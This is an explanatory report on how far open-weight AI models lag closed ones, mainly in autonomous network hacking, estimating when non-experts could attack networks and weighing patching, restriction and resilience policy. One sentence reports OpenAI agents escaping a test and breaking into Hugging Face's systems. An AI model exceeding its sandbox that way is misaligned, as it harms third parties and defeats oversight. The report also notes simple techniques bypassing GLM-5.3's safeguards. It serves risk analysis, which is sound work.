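task length for closed models / task length for open models = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

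So when an open-weight model can manage a seven-hour task, the best closed model can manage one of about 12 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

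That October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at the top of AISI's range, using a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. They counted back from October, but Z.ai had planned to publish the weights in late August, so the lag at release was probably nearer five months. Their estimate therefore doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

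| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General, best American open-weight model | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months, counted in October 2026 |

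These lags end when the weights are published, but most people can't run the largest models at home because they need a server. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings on the subject, includes no later measurement of this lag. It could have grown or shrunk since then, because both small models and frontier models have improved.

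### Why the real lag may be longer

Scores on well-known public tests can rise faster than ability, because developers can tune a model to the tests or its training data may include the questions. *How far behind are open models* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. If the private tests are closer to real use, the usual estimates of the lag are several months too low.

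SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the measured gap also depends on the era of the benchmarks. On one era's set, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, almost matching the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But once the best models all score near the top of a test, the test can no longer show much of a lead.

Realistic work can also expose weaknesses that short questions miss. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks, where closed models did best. The security company Irregular found something similar in hacking. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long sessions than GLM-5.2, but its research into new flaws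 still did not demonstrate a security impact.

A short lag can also come with a large gap in ability if closed models are improving quickly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Around two months later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight hacking model at its release, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

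AISI may have slightly overstated the lag of open-weight models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. But closed developers may have reached a given score in private well before they released the model, which would make the true lag longer than AISI estimated.

### Combining the lags

A user can start only when the last part of an agent is available, and a non-expert then needs some time to learn about the tool and get results from it. A rough estimate is therefore:

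date of non-expert use = max(M, F, C) + U

As before, M, F and C are the dates for the model, the framework and the computing power. Here, however, M counts only models that have no safeguards the developer can enforce, and C counts only computing power the user can afford. U is the uptake time.

We take the latest of the first three dates instead of adding the waits, because the waits run at the same time. If a model takes five months to arrive, a framework three and cheap computing two, the user waits five months in total. When frameworks already exist, F has passed before the wait begins and adds no delay. It would add delay only if a new ability needed a new kind of framework that nobody could build until the model was out.

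People who already run a framework with an older model can adopt a new ability very quickly, since they may only have to change a setting. Someone starting from nothing could take months.

The model and framework dates also affect each other. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Adding cheap software around the models then closed the gap. A better framework can therefore bring M forward by making an older model good enough.

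### The small simulated network

AISI's test network "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and deliberate weaknesses. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average (AISI).

Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model known to have finished the simulated network attack, succeeding once in ten attempts in a joint US and UK test. Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights at the end of July, and according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it published them after the test. Measured by first complete success, the lag was about four months.

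The lag was longer when measured by average progress. The US standards agency NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps, which puts Kimi K3 five or six months behind. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time.

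GLM-5.3 followed Kimi K3 by about a month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, treat it as similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks. They also report that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a rival product, but Lee and Barry likewise placed GLM-5.3 only slightly below the best closed models of April. Four to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the model's lag.

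Frameworks were already available in April, and so was affordable computing power for anyone willing to use a hosted version of an open-weight model. A full run on the network cost AISI's researchers about $85 with Opus 4.6. At list prices, the same number of tokens would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither model finished. If Kimi K3 cost as much as GLM-5.2 and kept succeeding once in ten attempts, each success would cost $460 on average, which most people who would want to try could afford.

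Of the inputs, uptake time has by far the weakest evidence. The record of ARTEX suggests that capable groups can start within about a month, and members of the public were queuing for help with OpenClaw about three and a half months after its first commit. The amateur who breached 14 companies needed less than about seven months, because he used Opus 4.5, which was about that old when OALABS published his logs. The range of one to six months is a judgement based on these cases, none of which measured how long novices took to master a new hacking ability.

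| | Small network | Hardest network |
|---|---|---|
| First known success | April 2026 | November 2026 |
| Wait for an open-weight model | 4 to 5 months | 4 to 7 months, projected |
| Wait for a framework | None | None, if existing ones are good enough |
| Extra wait for affordable computing | None, if hosted | Probably none, if hosted |
| Uptake | 1 to 6 months | 1 to 6 months |
| First non-expert use | September 2026 to March 2027 | April to December 2027 |

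The dates are for the first non-experts. If uptake follows an S-curve, most users arrive much later. If the 2025 finding still holds, someone who insisted on using a gaming card might have to wait until April 2027 for a model that could run on it and attack the small network, and uptake time would add to that wait.

The earliest date in the range for the small network has already passed. No known case proves that a non-expert has used an agent this way against a comparable real network, but such a case could easily go unnoticed. Some easier attacks had reached amateurs before any model finished AISI's test.

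### The hardest simulated network

The table's right-hand column is much more speculative, because it projects past lags onto an ability that no open-weight model is known to have. AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

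*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Five hours was the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Cost would not keep many people from attempting such an attack if they had an equally good model.

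The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, that the network was small, and that it used none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But a human directing the agent or a larger budget might have produced better results.

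The whole range of dates may be a few weeks too late. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but GPT-6 Astra was on Epoch AI's index by 23 October, so the ability existed before the test. Someone with stolen access to a closed model would not have to wait for open weights, though the model's safeguards would still apply. If the lag of eight to ten months on private tests is the right one, first use would come between August 2027 and March 2028. A trial with novices and current agents would narrow the range most, because it would measure uptake, which is now a guess.

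### Why a lead can last while access widens

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why closed developers can stay ahead even as everyone else catches up with their earlier models. Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level. More people can then afford to reach that level (the "access effect"), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). Because the performance effect also helps the biggest spenders, they tend to discover new abilities first.

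If spending stayed constant and efficiency were all that mattered, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level would be:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

If a leading developer spends ten times as much as a follower and efficiency triples each year, the follower would lag by about 2.1 years. For the lag to be six months, the leader could spend only 1.7 times as much. Open-weight developers therefore either spend more than people assume or catch up in other ways, such as using published research or training on closed models' answers.

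The continuing lead is useful to defenders if they can get the leaders' models, but it doesn't protect everyone. A hospital with an unpatched server is vulnerable to a model that can exploit that server, even if a much better model exists. The hospital needs to fix the server before the weaker model becomes available.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when frontier models first show a dangerous ability and ends when the ability becomes widely available. Toner argues that falling costs make it unrealistic to stop the spread permanently, and that trying would require very intrusive controls. She argues that governments should instead use the buffer to prepare. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time.

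### How much is a few months worth?

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. After a delay of d months, the share still open is:

share open = 2^(−d / h)

Here h is the time defenders take to fix half the remaining flaws, in this case two months. A four-month delay leaves a quarter of the flaws, and an eight-month delay leaves a sixteenth. Halving h has the same effect as doubling d, so helping defenders fix half the flaws in one month instead of two would have the same effect as extending a four-month delay to eight months.

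Two months is realistic for serious flaws that already have a patch. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers. At that rate, about 21% would remain unfixed after four months.

But the real curve flattens. About 8% of the flaws in Verizon's data were still open after a year, while the formula predicts 1%. By then, the people who patch quickly have mostly finished. More delay does little for the rest, who may have no security staff or may be using equipment they can't easily update.

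The share of open flaws also overstates how safe a delay makes any one organisation, because an attacker may need only one way in. If a company starts with n flaws and each is still open with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one remains is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each of ten flaws has a one-in-four chance of still being open, the chance that at least one is open is 94%. That chance takes almost eight months to fall below half. In practice flaws aren't independent, because a company that patches one promptly will probably patch the others too, so some companies are much safer than these figures imply and others are worse off. Still, removing three-quarters of all flaws may prevent far fewer than three-quarters of break-ins.

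Some evidence suggests that defenders use a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. But defenders must do more than find flaws. Mosk studied the same release and found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited.

Delay also helps simply by postponing harm. If a tool would cause ten serious breaches a month, withholding it for four months avoids 40 of them even if nobody patches anything, provided attackers have no substitute.

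### When delay buys little

Time helps defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but it does not stop new ones from appearing. Patches can also help attackers. Firefox's developers work in public, so outsiders can see a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

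If Z.ai had held the model back for another four months, Firefox users would have been safer from it during those months. But once the model was out, the same opening would have returned with the next set of fixes. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it would be a lasting improvement. This was a controlled test, so it shows that such attacks are possible and cheap, but not that criminals have carried them out.

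KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. This fits the reasoning above, because a company that patches in hours gains much more from a short delay than one that takes months. But many schools and small businesses can't patch that fast, so they would need software that updates itself or a supplier that patches for them.

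### Restrict, keep open or build resilience

People who want to restrict access argue that the same ability helps attackers sooner than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week the way ransomware groups can. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The same newsletter suggests that the alarm looks somewhat exaggerated, given early tests of other open-weight models.

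Even an open-weight developer can accept part of this argument. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. If half the remaining flaws are fixed every two months, two weeks is enough to fix about 15% of them. The delay might have been more useful for improving the model's safety controls, but Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that these stayed weak.

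Supporters of open tools reply that defenders need models they can run and control themselves. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues in the Next Web article that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into its systems. Mozilla makes a broader argument about ownership, citing speech models for the Māori language and crop diagnosis on phones in places without a signal, which the communities could not have rented from a large company. Restrictions on open weights could harm such projects unless they applied only to models with dangerous abilities.

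People who argue for resilience expect dangerous abilities to spread anyway. Toner would focus on using the buffer well, and the NCSC assumes in its advice that organisations will face more capable attackers whatever developers do. Resilience also helps against attackers who use closed models, stolen access or no AI. But organisations with the least money and skill have to do the most to achieve it.

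The main factual disagreement is about who gains more from a given model, and the answer may depend on the type of target. Delangue's example is a technically skilled company, while Papadatos has hospitals in mind. The two sides also disagree about whether preventing some attacks would justify letting a few companies or officials decide who gets access.

Restriction and resilience can complement each other, because delay is worth more when defenders fix flaws quickly. Keeping every tool open is harder to reconcile with restriction, since published weights can't be recalled. One compromise would be to give defenders early access to the few models that add a new ability, then publish the weights once patches exist for the most important flaws. This would still leave anyone slow to install the patches exposed, and it would work only if developers in other countries did the same.

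### What the bills in Congress would do

The three main proposals before the US Congress lean towards restriction. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
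|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

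The MONITOR Act would come closest to creating a deliberate buffer, because a regulator could withhold approval while defenders prepared. But a US regulator can't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing weights in China. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one about six, so blocking only American releases would leave the shorter lag unchanged.

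Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have started around June 2028. On the estimate above, non-experts would probably have been able to attack a network like Zero Energy several months earlier.
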